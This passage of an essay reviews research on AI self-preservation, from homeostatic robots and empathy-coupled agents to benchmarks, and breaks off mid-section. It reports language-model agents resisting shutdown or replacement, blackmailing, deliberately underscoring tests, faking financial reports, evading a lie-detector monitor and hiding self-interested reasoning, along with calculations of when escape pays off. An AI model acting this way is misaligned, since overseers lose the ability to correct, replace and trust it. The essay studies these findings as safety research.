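A chess program pursues a goal that its programmers chose, and nothing happens to the program if it loses. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued that an agent in an unpredictable world should also have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation", as living things do.

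Living things pursue survival through homeostasis, keeping the body's internal conditions within the range that supports life. A person who gets too cold feels uncomfortable and looks for a coat without having to think about death. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mind's expression of how well the body is doing. They think a machine might acquire a similar source of motives if it had a vulnerable body, built from soft materials, and a process for keeping that body in working order.

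A homeostatic drive can be more limited than a drive to last as long as possible. A machine trying to keep its temperature between 20 and 40 degrees has nothing more to do once it is in that range, but one trying to last as long as possible can always improve its chances by making another backup.

Man and Damasio expected people to worry that such robots would turn on their makers. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes their answer that the robots need not be dangerous if they could also "know about the feelings of others". They proposed two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. The blogger found this optimistic, and also feared that people would be making slaves, since these machines would want to live but have to obey us.

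Knowing what others feel doesn't make anyone kind, though, since a good swindler knows what his victims feel. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, similarly argued that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses, and that this promotes "sociopathic behaviors". They wanted machines that were vulnerable themselves and also shared the feelings of others.

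Damasio has since received a patent for one way of doing this, as Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* The machine would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them balanced. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. But designers would still have to decide which actions count as bad, as they already do when they choose rewards. Crable also notes that human sociopaths at least fear consequences for themselves. They have vulnerable bodies and want to stay alive, so these traits can't be enough to produce concern for others.

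### Can care grow out of vulnerability?

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that care for others could develop from an agent's own vulnerability. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. The agent is part of the world, so the world can damage its sensors, its limbs and even its program. Some damage is permanent.
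2. To avoid permanent damage for a long time, the agent should keep as many options open as it can. The technical term for this is empowerment, the influence that an agent's actions have over what happens next.
3. Other agents can increase or reduce its options, so it has reason to keep them capable and cooperative.
4. It can't fully control even its own body, so the line between itself and a reliable partner may blur, and it may come to look after the partner as part of itself.

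In a world without chance, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations it could bring about. An agent that could bring about eight has 3 bits of empowerment. A dead agent has none, because it can no longer affect what happens. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid death even if nobody gave it survival as a goal.

Unlike homeostasis, this sets no point at which a system has enough options. Omohundro also warned that almost any advanced AI would seek something close to control over its surroundings.

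The third step depends on whether the agent needs the others. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can gain options by restricting others, but they think this is usually short-sighted because it makes everyone more fragile. That is plausible between equals, but people gained many options by turning forests into farmland, and most of the animals living there had nothing to offer that would have made it worth stopping. The fourth step extends care to partners who are reliable and whose plans fit the agent's own future, so it wouldn't cover a person who is about to switch the machine off.

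Their argument about caution is better. An agent that has learned from experience that some damage can't be undone may avoid drastic gambles in general, including the ones that would be worst for us. They admit that a machine with a drive to persist might resist shutdown, but suggest that a machine that can reshape the world but has no stake in it may be more dangerous.

### What made simulated agents share

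We can test part of this in simulation. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, trained pairs of simple agents, each with an energy level that it had to maintain. A quantity *D*, the agent's drive, measures how far its energy is from where it should be, and the agent earns reward by reducing it:

reward = *β* × (*D* before − *D* after)

where *β* is a constant that sets the scale.

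Their first environment imitates a study in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and can't act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until the agent gets food. The Possessor chooses at each step between eating and passing food to the Partner. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

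Yoshida and Man compared two kinds of empathy. With cognitive empathy, the Possessor can see the Partner's energy level. With affective empathy, the Partner's need becomes part of the Possessor's own drive:

*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner)

They trained agents with neither kind, with one kind and with both, 20 times each.

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy? | Partner's need affects its own drive? | What the Possessor learned |
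|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shares |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely shares |
| Affective | No | Yes | Shares often, whether or not the Partner is hungry |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Shares mostly when the Partner is hungry |

Pairs survived for long periods only in the last two conditions, because the coupling makes sharing food worthwhile. An agent's *D* is 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor passes food, it skips a meal and takes a 10% chance of dropping to Low, which raises its *D* by 0.29 on average. Without the coupling, nothing offsets that increase. With the coupling, feeding the Partner also lowers the Possessor's *D* by half of 2.95, or about 1.47. For an agent looking one step ahead, any weight above 0.1 would be enough to make sharing worthwhile.

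In the second environment, the Partner is stuck at one end of a row of five squares and the food is at the other end, so the Possessor has to carry food across. In the third, both agents move around a field and either can help the other. At each step an agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move, and it will starve unless its partner brings food. Again, only agents with affective empathy learned to help. In one run, an agent collected a pellet, returned to its stranded partner and fed it until it could move again.

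In all these tests, the agents received exact information about their partners' condition. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) removed this advantage in the first two environments. Each agent now had an outward display, similar to a facial expression, that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its display, and then read the Partner's display in the same way. In the row of squares, pairs with cognitive empathy alone lasted about 350 steps, close to the 333 steps an unfed Partner would take to starve from its ideal energy level. Pairs with affective empathy lasted about 2,150 steps, and pairs with both lasted 2,600 to 2,800.

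### How far the simulations reach

These experiments support the claim that knowing about someone's need doesn't by itself produce help, but they give little support to the claim that care comes from vulnerability. The agents helped after Yoshida and Man had built the Partner's need into the agents' own drive, and Yoshida and Man concluded that helping requires some motivation beyond an agent's own homeostasis. The accidents in the third environment made both agents vulnerable, but uncoupled agents still didn't help each other.

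Christov-Moore and colleagues could fairly reply that their argument is about long-term interests, and that these agents were very short-sighted. The agents discounted the future by 1% per step, so a reward 2,000 steps away, about how long it would take for an agent to have an accident, was worth roughly two billionths of an immediate one. The agents therefore had almost no reason to keep a partner alive in case they needed rescuing later.

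The agents were also rewarded for comfort rather than survival. A Possessor that always eats stays High, so its drive never changes and it earns zero reward at each step. It also earns zero after the episode ends, so it loses nothing when its Partner starves and the episode ends for both of them. An agent that got a point for every step it survived would have had a selfish reason to share.

More capable systems raise problems that could not come up here. The largest of these agents had networks with 64 hidden units, could do little except move, eat and share, and couldn't alter their own drives. A system able to do so might remove the coupling as soon as it became inconvenient. It might also find it easiest to reduce its partner's apparent distress by changing the partner's display, much as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker faked its own observations. Reading displays worked because both agents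 produced them in exactly the same way, but a robot's low battery and a person's grief have much less in common.

### A story that ties the machine's fate to ours

Another way to make a survival drive safe is to convince the machine that it can survive only if humanity does. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes to do this with a worldview called Simulation Theology.

In this story, a being outside our universe runs it as a simulation to collect training data from human lives. Engineers train robots in simulated worlds for similar reasons. If humanity died out, or if human lives became too controlled or uniform to be useful, the being would have no reason to continue and would switch everything off, including the AI. The AI can't take humanity's place, because only human lives provide the data. The being also sees everything, so the AI can't hide any harm it does.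 Habdank claims only that nothing we know rules the story out.

The deterrent depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability the AI gives to the story
- *q*, the chance that a harmful plan would make the being intervene or end the simulation, if the story is true
- *L*, how much the AI values the simulation's continuation
- *G*, what the AI expects to gain from the plan

The plan is irrational if

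*pqL* > *G*

Suppose *p* is 10%, *q* is 5% and *L* is 1,000. Then *pqL* is 5, and the AI should reject a harmful plan that would gain it 4. If a good counterargument lowers *p* to 5%, *pqL* falls to 2.5 and the plan becomes attractive. If the AI doesn't believe the story at all, *pqL* is zero and the story won't deter it from any harmful plan.

Habdank accepts this, so he wants the AI to care about humanity's purpose first and treats the threat as a backstop. He also thinks it would be wrong to present the story as fact, so the AI would know that people had made it up to influence its behavior. He hopes moderate belief will be enough, because the AI cannot estimate *q* and should be careful. But an AI that takes this story seriously should also consider other stories, such as one in which the being is breeding AIs and will end any world where humans hold them back. If the AI thinks both stories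 are equally likely and the stakes are the same, the two threats cancel out.

Habdank argues that the story gives an AI no reason to resist being switched off, since the simulation will go on without it. That is true of the story, but it relies on the AI's desire to exist, which is itself a reason to resist. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 points in *L* come from the AI's own existence and 100 from humanity's. If people decide to delete the AI and it accepts, it loses 900 points for certain. If it is sure it can escape, and the being would again intervene with a 5% chance if the story is true, it loses only 5 points on average by escaping. The threat is therefore much too weak when people would most need it. Habdank lists shutdown resistance among the risks, and answers that an AI with this worldview should accept legitimate human decisions and object only openly.

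Nobody has trained a model on Simulation Theology. Habdank proposes comparing nine versions of one model. One would learn the full worldview, another would learn that its future depends on human welfare but nothing about a simulation, and a third would learn the same rules of conduct without the worldview. He says we should prefer the rules alone if they work as well.

### Why a survival drive may be the main danger

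The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues think AI should not have a goal of self-preservation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), they argue that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself would try to make sure people could not turn it off, in the extreme case by eliminating them. It would have reason to hide this goal until it was strong enough to succeed, but it might act sooner if a new version was about to replace it.

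Bengio and colleagues also doubt that mutual benefit would protect us for long. Two nuclear powers can keep the peace because each can destroy the other, and a predator that eats all its prey will starve. But developers design AI systems to do people's work, so the researchers think a closer comparison is an invasive species, which displaces native species and doesn't need them. This challenges the idea that a vulnerable machine will look after its partners because it needs them.

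An AI could acquire the goal of survival without anyone intending it, as a means to some other goal. In the *SurvAIval* tests, language-model agents already acted to preserve themselves in 26% of episodes. Bengio and colleagues add that some people may give an AI this goal on purpose, because they underestimate the danger or think the profit justifies it, because they want AI to replace humanity, or because they mean well and simply want a more human-like machine to interact with. Man and Damasio have more serious reasons than this last group, but good motives don't make a machine safer.

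Bengio and colleagues would prefer to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world. If that is possible, we may not need to ask what the machine would do to survive. But many developers want agents, so it still matters whether an agent could do without a survival drive.

### Machines that don't mind being off

Sam Mao thinks it could. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, describes an agent for which its own existence adds nothing beyond what it contributes to the task. Let *s* and *s′* be two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is running. Let *U* be how much the agent values a state, and *G* how well that state achieves its goal. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

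*U*(*s*) − *U*(*s′*) = *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s′*)

An indifferent AI gives no weight to survival for its own sake. Mao's example is an AI whose goal is to preserve and expand human knowledge. If it valued its own survival, it might exaggerate how indispensable it was and withhold information that a replacement would need. An indifferent one would point out its own weaknesses and help a better successor take over.

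The formula leaves the instrumental motive in place, and Mao says the archive AI may resist a shutdown it considers unjustified, for the sake of the archive. To weaken this motive, Mao proposes rewarding each task separately, so that the system gains nothing by surviving until the next one, and rewarding the system for making itself easy to replace. Mao also wants a structural ban on the system planning for its own continued existence.

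A system might get around the ban by planning for "task continuity" or "operational integrity" instead. Mao recognises this and suggests banning anything that varies with whether the system is running, whatever it is called. But a delivery robot's battery level also varies with whether the robot is running, and a robot that can't plan for its battery could run out of power before it reaches the customer. Nobody has shown how to ban the dangerous planning without also banning useful planning like this.

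It is also hard to tell whether a system is really indifferent to its own survival. Mao distinguishes a system that has no preference for continuing from one that has the preference but learned in training not to express it. Both will say calmly that they don't mind being replaced. As they become more capable, the first stays safe in this respect, but the second gains more ways to act on its hidden preference, such as making people dependent on it.

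Mao trained a small language model on 500 synthetic passages written in a tone of acceptance about ending. The score for language about its own future in its descriptions of itself then fell from 0.73 to 0.57. Training on passages about wanting to persist didn't have this effect. As Mao acknowledges, this shows that a model can learn to write in an accepting tone, but doesn't establish which of the two kinds of system it is.

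Indifference is also hard to preserve. A system that values being indifferent may resist changes that would make it less so, protecting its character instead of its existence. Mao proposes building indifference into the system without making it something the system values, just as a thermostat responds to temperature without valuing that ability. Outside monitoring would check that the indifference lasted. But a system that doesn't value its indifference has no reason to keep it when rewriting itself, and Mao leaves open whether it would last.

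### When its survival and our interests conflict

The two sides differ most clearly when people want to switch off a machine that is doing no harm. Suppose a hospital decides to retire a care robot to save money. If the robot refuses, the administrators will be annoyed, but nobody will suffer much. Say shutdown counts as 3 points of harm to the robot, and refusal as 1 point of harm to the administrators. A robot with Yoshida and Man's coupling gives the administrators' harm half weight, so it compares 3 with 0.5 and resists. It would give in only if it cared more than three times as much about harm to them as about harm to itself. Empathy responds to distress, but people often have good reasons to switch off a machine without being in distress.

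A robot that cared about the patients' welfare but not its own survival would accept being shut down if the patients lost nothing by it. If it thought they would be worse off, it might resist, but the hospital could persuade it by providing a good replacement. A replacement would make no difference to a robot that wanted to live.

The case for vulnerability is stronger when the machine's goal is badly chosen. A machine indifferent to its own survival might destroy itself and much else to achieve the wrong goal, while one that wanted to survive might hold back. However, it would hold back only from dangers it shared with us, and a pandemic or a poisoned river could kill many people without damaging any computers.

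Yoshida and Man didn't test an agent driven only by its partner's need. Such an agent would still have a reason to eat, because it needs energy to carry food to its partner, but no reason to put its own meals first. It could also still learn from its own display how to read its partner's, since it would have an energy level even if it didn't care about it. If it looked after its partner as well as the coupled agents did, there would be little reason to also give a caring machine a survival drive.

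## Do today's language models value their own survival for its own sake?

A language model that resists shutdown may want to finish its work, or it may be writing what people and fictional robots usually say in that position. It may also put some weight on its own survival. Chin recounts that in 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies would resort to blackmail to avoid replacement in a simulated office, and Palisade Research found that some models interfered with a shutdown while they had maths problems left to solve. Neither result shows which of these explanations is correct.

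Researchers can test this by making sure the task will succeed without the model and seeing whether it still resists deletion. They can also keep the decision the same but change whether the model or another program faces deletion. A model that values its own survival should resist more when it is the one facing deletion.

### Agents who have to decide about themselves

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried both changes in *SurvAIval*, released in November 2026. In each of its 142 scenarios, a language model acts as an agent with software tools, and a second model plays the human it works for. The human raises a problem, and the agent discovers that solving it will lead to its shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The human then leaves the decision to the agent. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report faults in its own dose checks, knowing the report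 will get it decommissioned.

The researchers ran 15 models through these scenarios for a total of 6,944 episodes. The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse what would happen to them in 26.4% of episodes, and in 70% of those cases the step the human needed never took place. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These figures count all resistance, whatever the reason. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. The researchers counted this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, but a careful employee might do the same before taking an irreversible step.

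Agents most often explained their resistance by citing what would happen to them (37% of cases), followed by the task (30%) and the effect on other people (19%). To test how much these reasons mattered, the researchers took 12 scenarios in which every factor pushed the agent towards resisting, and changed one factor at a time.

| Situation | Resisted | Resisted, citing its own fate | Resisted, citing the task |
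|---|---|---|---|
| The agent faces deletion, and the work will probably fail without it | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| The agent faces restriction instead of deletion | 21% | 3% | 12% |
| The work will get done without the agent | 22% | 10% | 6% |
| A better successor is ready | 25% | 9% | 9% |

Making the work safe halved the cases in which agents cited the task, but didn't affect the cases in which they cited their own fate. Replacing deletion with restriction had the opposite effect. This is what we would expect if some of the resistance came from caring about the task and some from caring about survival. (The changes in the last row are small enough to be chance.)

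An agent has little reason to object to deletion if nobody is going to delete it, so some of the drop from 10% to 3% might only mean that agents gave different reasons for resisting. But overall resistance also fell, from 30% to 21%, so their behavior changed too. A bigger problem is that making one task safe doesn't remove every instrumental motive. The scenarios don't rule out that an agent wants to survive so it can help with later tasks.

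The Carnegie Mellon researchers warn that an agent's stated reason may not be its actual one. For three of the models, they could compare what the agent told the human with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted in 79 of these episodes. Its reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of them, but it told the human so in only 17 of those. Kimi K3's reasoning was mostly about the people who depended on it.

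The models that resisted most also don't fit the idea of a survival drive very well. Claude Haiku 5.5 was highly sensitive to its own fate, and the share of episodes in which it blocked the outcome fell by 39 percentage points when it faced restriction instead of deletion. But it nearly always resisted by objecting openly or stalling. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its cases, but its behavior barely changed whichever pressure the researchers lowered. A model protecting its existence should have resisted less when its existence was safe.

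Agents resisted most often, in 69% of episodes, when the human wanted them to give up access or computing power. Resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision. An agent that wanted above all to survive would resist shutdown more than the loss of computing power, because it would still exist with less computing power. But having less may make its job harder, which suggests that much of this resistance was about completing tasks.

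### Changing who bears the cost

The same researchers built four pairs of scenarios in which the agent faces the same decision but the consequences differ.

| The agent's job | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare data for a lie detector | The detector will monitor the agent: 21% | It will monitor another agent or a human: 7% |
| Take a short knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
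| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |
| Choose which services survive a cost cut | The agent would go: 51% | An ordinary tool would go: 64% |

The percentages show how often agents did the job dishonestly or failed to do what the human needed. In the lie detector case, agents behaved worse when they themselves had something to lose, and concern for others can't easily explain this. The knowledge test is also some evidence that agents value survival for its own sake, because no unfinished work depends on the result. However, the researchers didn't include a version in which a high score would delete some other model, so we can't tell whether agents that deliberately scored low wanted to survive or would have done the same to save any model. Even with deletion at stake, agents answered honestly about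 three times out of four.

The results for the clinic's notes suggest otherwise. Few agents objected to deleting themselves when only they would be lost, but more than half resisted when a free clinic would lose its records. The researchers counted keeping or copying the memory as resistance because agents could have just told the human about the notes. In the cost-cutting test, agents protected themselves 51% of the time and an ordinary tool 64% of the time, and none of those protecting the tool mentioned their own fate. The difference may be chance, so we can't conclude that agents care more about tools. But without the tool comparison, we might have taken the 51% as evidence of a survival instinct.

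### Arguing for whichever system they are

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, checked whether models' answers were consistent and ignored the reasons the models gave. They told a model that it was a company's current AI system, showed it the test scores of a possible replacement, and asked whether the company should switch. Then they showed the same model the same scores but told it that it was the replacement. The replacement always scored better on average, by up to five percentage points. A company might reasonably decide that a small improvement isn't worth switching for, but the model's advice shouldn't depend on which system it is told it is.

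The researchers counted a scenario as self-preservation if the model favored itself both times. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and it was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. Random answers would favor the model both times in 25% of scenarios and go against it both times in another 25%. Five of the six models the researchers checked went against themselves both times in 1% of scenarios or fewer, so random answering alone doesn't explain their bias.

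The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which voted against itself both times in about 24% of scenarios. In a separate test with real product names and published scores, it accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores, so its very low rate may show deference more than good judgment.

A model that favors itself both as the current system and as the replacement may not want to survive. It may just be arguing for whichever side it is given, as a lawyer does. Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the same scores from an outsider's position, and found that the outsider's answers agreed more with the replacement's than with the current system's. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from systems resisting replacement. But the replacement had the better scores in every scenario, so even a biased advocate for it would often give the right answer. The comparison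 therefore can't distinguish a wish to survive from a habit of taking one's own side.

Whatever the motive was, it didn't outweigh everything else. Models resisted most when the replacement was less than two points better, and many stopped resisting as the gap grew. An agent whose highest good was its own survival would resist a much better replacement just as firmly as a slightly better one. These models behaved as if *w*, the weight on survival in the earlier formula, were small.

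The bias also depended heavily on wording and on how long the model reasoned. The researchers tried several changes on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering.

| What the researchers added | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 33% |
| The replacement is a competitor | 81% | 39% |
| The replacement is a further-trained version of the current system | 68% | 17% |
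| An instruction to accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

People don't usually stop wanting to live after thinking about it for a few minutes, so the difference between the two versions is evidence against a deep-seated preference for survival. The reasoning version might have detected that it was being tested and given the answer people seemed to want. But the model's bias didn't increase when the researchers suppressed its internal signal for being tested.

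When given real product names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time but Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%. If this is a preference for survival at all, it is a preference for the product line's survival, and what a model takes "I" to refer to clearly matters.

### Asking for secret thoughts

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 dilemmas. In each, the model could either obey the law and probably be shut down, or save itself by doing something harmful. It had to give two answers, one with the "superficial thoughts" it would show users and one with the "inner thoughts" nobody would ever know.

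| Model | Harmful choice in the thoughts for users | Harmful choice in the "inner thoughts" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 1% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning version) | 25% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.1 refused to choose in about a third of cases, so its low rates don't show what it would do if it had to decide.

Lu and colleagues concluded that many models hide dangerous intentions behind harmless replies. The figures for GPT-5-Chat are dramatic, but the question encourages a contrast between public statements and secret thoughts. A novelist asked to write both for a character would make them differ, since otherwise there would be no point in having both. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B chose the harmful option in its public reply and the harmless one in its private thoughts, which makes little sense as concealment. Lu and colleagues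 acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts.

Later experiments by the same researchers suggest how much the question matters. When they asked three small models for a single choice, without any secret thoughts, Llama 3.1 8B chose harm in 4% of cases, compared with 46% in its "inner thoughts". For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 8% and 26%. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 8% to 46% when the researchers added a reminder that a system that is shut down can't fulfil its mission. This fits an instrumental motive, although the reminder also included a warning that the model would become a "useless entity", which might appeal to a wish to exist.

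They also tested four models as a company's financial manager, five times each. Each model knew that repeated losses would lead to its replacement. All of them reported the figures correctly in two profitable years, but by the third year of losses they were inventing profits in 40% to 80% of runs. No one asked these models for secret thoughts, so the result is harder to dismiss. But the models had no losses to hide in the profitable years. To tell whether the threat of replacement caused the lying, we would need to see what the same models did in loss-making years without that threat.

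Lu and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation, and found that it was stronger in three small models when they made harmful choices. Artificially weakening the pattern made those choices rarer, and strengthening it made them more common. So the pattern affects whether the models protect themselves. It could be a preference, but a model would presumably also need such a pattern to write good characters who want to live.

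### A model that was taught to value its survival

We can compare these models with one whose trainers gave it a survival value on purpose. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) wrote a short constitution that made continued operation a central value. A larger model used it to answer 454 questions, such as "Are you alive?", three times each. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on these 1,362 answers.

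The larger model had rewritten one version of the answers to argue more explicitly and persistently for continuing. In another version, a different model had removed the assistant's personal stake but kept practical arguments, such as the cost of switching systems. The researchers tested the trained models in 36 new conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and another model scored each from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. Training on the explicit answers had the strongest effect.

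The resulting assistant brought up its own survival even when this was unwelcome. In one conversation, which scored 8, it worked for a university help desk that was moving to new accounts. The user asked several times for a short note about an incident, not a sales pitch, but the model kept recommending that the university keep it available during the move.

Yet the model defended its survival almost entirely as a means to other ends. In the training answers, the case against shutting the assistant down is that this would waste the context it had built up, interrupt unfinished work and make the assistant less helpful. Someone who read only these arguments would conclude that the model wanted to survive for its users' sake, although its constitution had made continued operation a central value. This is a good reason to doubt what any model says about its motives. A model with a final value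 may give instrumental reasons for it because people find those persuasive.

Under the constitution, the model also had to be honest about its conflict of interest, avoid manipulation and accept that humans have the final say. The help desk assistant was annoying, but it didn't refuse to work or deceive anyone. So, at least in conversation, a small model can value its survival and still obey. Resistance in other models therefore doesn't directly measure how much they value survival.

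### Which explanation fits best?

Concern for unfinished work explains the clinic's notes, the resistance to losing computing power, and the drop in resistance when the work was safe. Chin goes further and attributes self-preserving behavior in general to goals combined with tools and awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct. That doesn't explain why agents did worse work on a lie detector when it would monitor them, or why they cited their own fate no less often when the work was safe.

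Imitation could explain some of what is left. Language models learn from human writing, and most people who write about their own deaths would rather avoid them. Computers in fiction usually don't want to be switched off either. If models pick up the attitude this way, training them on different text should weaken it, and there is some evidence that it does. Chin reports that Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and that its rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%. But the principles might account for most of that drop.

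A preference learned by imitation can be a real preference. People got their desire to live from natural selection, and it is still theirs. A model that picked up a similar desire from human writing might also have it, and would be just as hard to switch off as one that acquired the desire another way.

Role-play is a stronger rival explanation, because a model playing a character doesn't have to want what the character wants. It fits the role-reversal results and the "inner thoughts" well. In *SurvAIval*, two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers could read said in at least 95% of episodes that they were probably in a test, but still resisted in 29% and 48% of them. They may have been playing the part they thought the test called for. One of the two, Qwen3.8-27B, kept referring to the goal in its instructions, which the Carnegie Mellon researchers thought looked more like playing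 a part than protecting itself. But if an agent has real tools, its resistance can be dangerous even when it is only playing a part.

I think it's plausible that some models have a weak preference for their own continuation, and that this explains some of their behavior. The lie detector and the knowledge test are the best evidence for it. But the preference, if it exists, is easy to outweigh, varies greatly between models, and applies to whatever system the model has just read that it is. None of these studies found a model that treats survival as its highest good.

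### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which is to be useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behavior. The Spec has a section headed "No other objectives", and a wish to survive for its own sake would be another objective.

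Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* instead addresses the model directly and describes the character the company hopes it will have. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because so much of its training consists of human text. This is close to the imitation explanation, and those concepts may include human ideas about death. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as neither a science-fiction robot nor a digital human, and to explore its existence "with curiosity and openness". If a model fears shutdown because robots in stories do, or because people fear death, persuading it that it is neither a fictional robot nor a human could reduce that fear.

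Rules like these describe what developers want, and Anthropic admits that Claude's behavior may not always match its constitution. Developers also can't solve the problem simply by training a model until it passes the tests. Migliarini and colleagues ask them not to train models to pass the role-reversal test, because a model could learn to give consistent answers while whatever made it resist replacement stayed the same.

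## What exactly is supposed to survive when minds can be copied and changed?

After reading that they are a particular system, language models tend to defend that system, so what a model would protect depends on what it takes itself to be. People seldom have to think about this, because each person has one body and one history. A program can run on a thousand machines at once, and its owners can rewrite half of it overnight. Until someone settles which copies and rewritten versions count as the same program, the goal "survive" doesn't determine what it should do.

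### One patient, two survivors

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit considers the human version of this problem. He imagines a machine that records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy. Some people think this would be a fast way to travel. Others think he would die and a replica would take over his life.

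He argued that it doesn't matter much which of them is right. Suppose that each half of his brain could support a normal mental life. If surgeons destroyed one half and put the other into a new body, most people would agree that he had survived. Now suppose they put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, and each is related to him exactly as the single survivor was. He can't be both of them, since they are different people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. Strictly speaking, then, he no longer exists. But it is hard to see what he has lost, because each half has done as well as the surviving half did in the first operation.

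Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival, and that what does matter is mostly psychological continuity, which includes lasting memories, intentions and traits of character. If surgeons were about to transplant each half of its brain into a different body, an agent that cared only about strict identity would ask them to destroy one half, so that only one person woke up.

He also thought some questions about identity have no answer. If surgeons replaced half of his cells with exact duplicates, we could know everything that happened and still not know whether to call the result "him". He compared this to asking whether an audio system is still the same one after its owner has replaced half the components.

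An agent that maximises its survival can't leave open what counts as survival, because it has to give every outcome a number. If its designers say it survives as long as at least half of its parts remain, it will let a mechanic replace 49% of them and do almost anything to stop him replacing 51%. They could instead treat survival as a matter of degree, and score it by multiplying the share of the original mind that remains by the number of years it lasts. Suppose each upgrade keeps 90% of the mind and doubles its expected lifespan. Each upgrade then multiplies the score by 1.8, so the agent should accept every one it is offered. After ten upgrades, 35% of the original mind remains, and after fifty, about half a percent.

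The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that cells and memories might matter because they make up a person's survival, even if they don't matter in themselves. Parfit replied with the case of a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart still beats. If the heartbeat is worth nothing in itself, he argued, it can't become valuable just because it lets us call the patient "alive". This is awkward for anyone who values survival as such, since they have to care whether a word like "alive" applies.

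*The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* (2001), a dissertation written against Parfit, defends the view that what matters is continuing to be conscious or recovering consciousness, and that this requires identity. It also says there is plausibly a sharp line between the cases in which a person survives and those in which someone else takes her place. But an engineer would still have to guess where that line was. As Parfit pointed out, nobody could discover it, because a perfect replica would also believe that he was the original.

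### Becoming someone better

In 1971 Parfit suggested that believing in a special fact of identity makes people more depressed by the thought of death. The extropian Max More agreed with much of Parfit's theory, but in the *Abstract* of his 1995 doctoral dissertation (More 2014) he denied that the theory makes death less significant. He also proposed defining death as the loss of information rather than of heartbeat or consciousness.

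Max More thought that philosophers had overrated memory. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), he imagined acquiring all of Winston Churchill's memories while remaining timid and uninterested in politics. He concluded that he would not be Churchill, because he would interpret the memories with his own personality. He ranked ordinary beliefs only just above memory and gave more weight to lasting dispositions such as courage or suspicion.

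This ranking matters for AI agents that keep their memories outside the model. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that when such an agent gets a new model, most of its stored information about itself remains, but the new model may use it differently. By More's standard, the upgraded agent could be like the timid man with Churchill's memories.

More also asked why we should value remaining unchanged. He thought people could reasonably care less about losing some connection with their present selves if the change brought them closer to their ideal selves. This is sensible for someone who wants to become wiser or kinder, but an agent whose only ideal is to last longer could use the same reasoning to justify any change that helps it last.

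### Telling a model what it is

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested what happens when a model learns a definition of "I". They wrote five definitions and trained each into five open models, using 1,200 questions and answers per definition. The answers stated what the model is and when it ends. Another model checked that none expressed a preference, intention or value judgment, or claimed that the model was conscious.

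The trained models then played the role of a system that checks records. A maintainer proposed a permanent change, such as deleting every copy of the current weights and replacing them with new ones that worked equally well, and let the model decide. The table shows how often models rejected the change that would end each kind of self.

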